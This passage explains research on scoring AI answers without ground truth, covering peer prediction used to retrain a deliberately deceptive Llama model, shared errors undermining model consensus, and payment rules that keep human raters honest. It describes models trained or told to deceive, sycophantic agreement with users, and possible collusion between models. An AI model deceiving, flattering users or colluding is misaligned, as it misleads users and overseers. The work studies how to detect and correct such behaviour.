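Another method scores written answers without asking anyone to predict percentages. In Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, several models answer the same question, and a separate model called the expert estimates how likely each answer is. An answer's score is

ln P(another model's answer, after the expert has seen this one) − ln P(the same answer, before),

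averaged over the other models and experts. If reading one answer raises the expert's estimate for another from 10% to 40%, the first answer scores ln 4, or 1.39. The idea is that an honest and informative answer helps predict what others will write, including their mistakes, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether this score could repair a model trained to deceive. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then had four copies of the model, one of them instructed to deceive, answer questions from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects. The expert, SmolLM-135M, was about a sixtieth of the size of the models it scored. The researchers used its scores to build 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers and trained the deceptive model to prefer the high-scoring ones.

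This recovered most of the lost accuracy without using the correct answers. It also worked better than asking a model, even one with 7 billion parameters, to judge the answers' quality directly. The expert only has to detect how one answer bears on another and, unlike a judge, doesn't have to recognise a good answer.

Separate tests measured how well the scores distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones. Direct judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked better as the size gap grew, including when the answering models were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Adding answering models or experts also helped. Peer prediction took roughly 20 to 80 hours of processor time on the full set of questions, compared with 10 to 30 for a direct judge.

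These results concern deliberate deception, and the researchers did not measure whether models agreed with users' mistakes. Three of the four copies were not told to deceive, which gave honest answers an advantage. If most of the models had repeated the same misconception, their answers could have predicted each other just as well. The proof that honesty is the best policy assumes either a shared prior or a large and varied pool of models and experts. It covers a single model that decides to lie, and Qiu and colleagues largely leave the harder problem of collusion between models to future research.

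### Consensus among models with the same mistakes

Models often make the same mistakes. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 335 yes-or-no or true-or-false questions and collected 25 answers per model for each question and setting. They tried several ways of combining the answers, including a majority vote and a rule called "surprisingly popular", which Prelec and two co-authors proposed in 2017.

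The surprisingly popular rule picks the answer that is more common than respondents predicted. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 80% wrongly say yes, while the average prediction is that 92% will. "No" then gets 20% of the votes, more than the predicted 8%, so the rule correctly selects it. This works because a minority knows the answer and the group underestimates how large that minority is.

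The table shows the results for GPT-OSS-120B, one of the larger models.

| Type of question | Average single answer | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 80% | 80% | 82% |
| Common sense | 65% | 41% | 46% |
| Expert knowledge | 12% | 9% | 8% |
| Future events | 49% | 45% | 50% |

None of the rules reliably improved accuracy across models and subjects. Majority voting made GPT-OSS-120B much less accurate on common-sense questions, and it can also reduce accuracy when human raters share a mistake.

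The surprisingly popular rule was misleading on the expert questions, where the opposite of its answer was correct 80% of the time. That figure is imprecise because there were only 35 of these questions, and on the other subjects the opposite answer did about as well as chance. A developer therefore can't use the direction of the surprise to identify the truth without already knowing what kind of question it is.

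Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute these failures to shared errors. In a separate test with mathematics problems, when several models got the same question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Models even made similar choices when the researchers showed them a string of random characters and told them to pick A, B, C or D. The models were also better at predicting each other's answers than at judging which answers were correct.

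Using a variety of models may therefore add less independence than it seems to. The five models were much weaker than today's best, which would answer more of these questions correctly. But Denisov-Blanch and colleagues cite earlier evidence that more capable models make more similar errors, so agreement among better models on the remaining questions would not necessarily be more trustworthy.

A score that rewards surprising answers avoids one of these dangers. If all 64 responses repeat the user's view and predict that everyone will, each earns zero, whereas a reward for agreement would give them all full marks. Mytsyk and colleagues cite this as a reason to reward surprise. But when every response earns the same, the training algorithm has no reason to favour one over another, so it does not correct a model that has settled on a falsehood. The score can also reward a falsehood before the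 model settles on it. If 90% of responses repeat the falsehood when the average prediction was 70%, each of those responses earns an information score of 0.25.

The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different problems. SmolLM3 could usually produce the correct answer, and the reward kept it from abandoning that answer under pressure. On the expert questions, most of the models' answers were wrong even without a user to please, so there was little knowledge for any scoring rule to recover. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest instead using predicted agreement to flag risky questions and send them to a search tool or another outside check.

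### Paying human raters

Prelec designed the truth serum for people, and researchers have used it in surveys. MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* page lists a 2012 study of questionable research practices, and projects on medical diagnoses and political forecasts. But most of the work so far on people who rate chatbots' answers is theoretical. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes peer prediction as a way to use payments to draw out truthful opinions when there is no ground truth, and argues that the payment scheme affects which preferences a developer observes. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) proves that suitable charges can make raters report their opinions truthfully, but notes that most existing RLHF systems don't impose them.

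Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a payment rule for comparisons between two items, with RLHF as one intended use. Each person needs to judge only one pair. The rule combines bonuses with penalties and assumes that if people tend to prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C at least as strongly. Under this assumption, each person does best by reporting honestly when others do, and no other strategy that everyone could share pays more. Experiments on two real-world datasets supported the theory.

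The form of payment can also undo the incentive to be honest. Peer prediction normally guarantees that honesty gives a rater the highest average score, which is enough if pay rises in proportion to the score. But companies often prefer to pay a fixed bonus to everyone who scores above a threshold. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows that raters may then do better by lying.

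Suppose each of two raters judges 20% of answers to be wrong, and both judge the same answer to be wrong 10% of the time. Peer Truth Serum gives each rater 1/0.2 = 5 points if they match on "wrong" and 1/0.8 = 1.25 if they match on "correct". An honest rater averages 1.375 points per answer, and one who always says "wrong" averages only 1. But if the company pays a bonus only for a score of 5 on a single answer, always saying "wrong" doubles the chance of getting it, from 10% to 20%.

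Zhang and colleagues therefore look for stochastically dominant rules, under which honesty gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy. One solution is to use the score to set the rater's chance of winning a lottery. If 5 points guarantees a prize and lower scores give a proportionate chance, the honest rater wins 27.5% of the time and the one who always says "wrong" wins 20%. But luck then decides much of each rater's pay. Dividing the questions into groups and holding a separate lottery for each reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

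Their other solution, enforced agreement, fixes how many times each verdict counts in a rater's score. If the rule requires 20 "wrong" verdicts in 100 and a rater gives only 10, the scoring program changes 10 randomly chosen "correct" verdicts to "wrong" before comparing the full set with another rater's. A rater can no longer gain by giving the popular verdict too often. For questions with two possible verdicts, Zhang and colleagues prove that this makes honesty the best strategy under any threshold if the raters' judgements are positively correlated.

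Tests of these rules used simulated raters, with patterns of agreement taken from real labels of chemical compounds and tweets. In a simulation with 50 raters and 500 compound-labelling tasks, enforced agreement with a threshold bonus needed the smallest budget to produce a given level of effort. None of the tests involved chatbots' answers or payments to real people.

Even a payment rule that makes lying unprofitable may discourage chatbot raters from checking facts. Checking takes time, but raters can tell immediately whether an answer sounds confident. If most of them rely on that impression, their verdicts will predict each other well, and a rater who checks and finds a mistake may earn less than one who doesn't look. To test for this, an experiment could give two groups of raters answers with known errors, pay one group by peer prediction and the other a flat rate, and compare how many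 agreeable falsehoods each group accepts.
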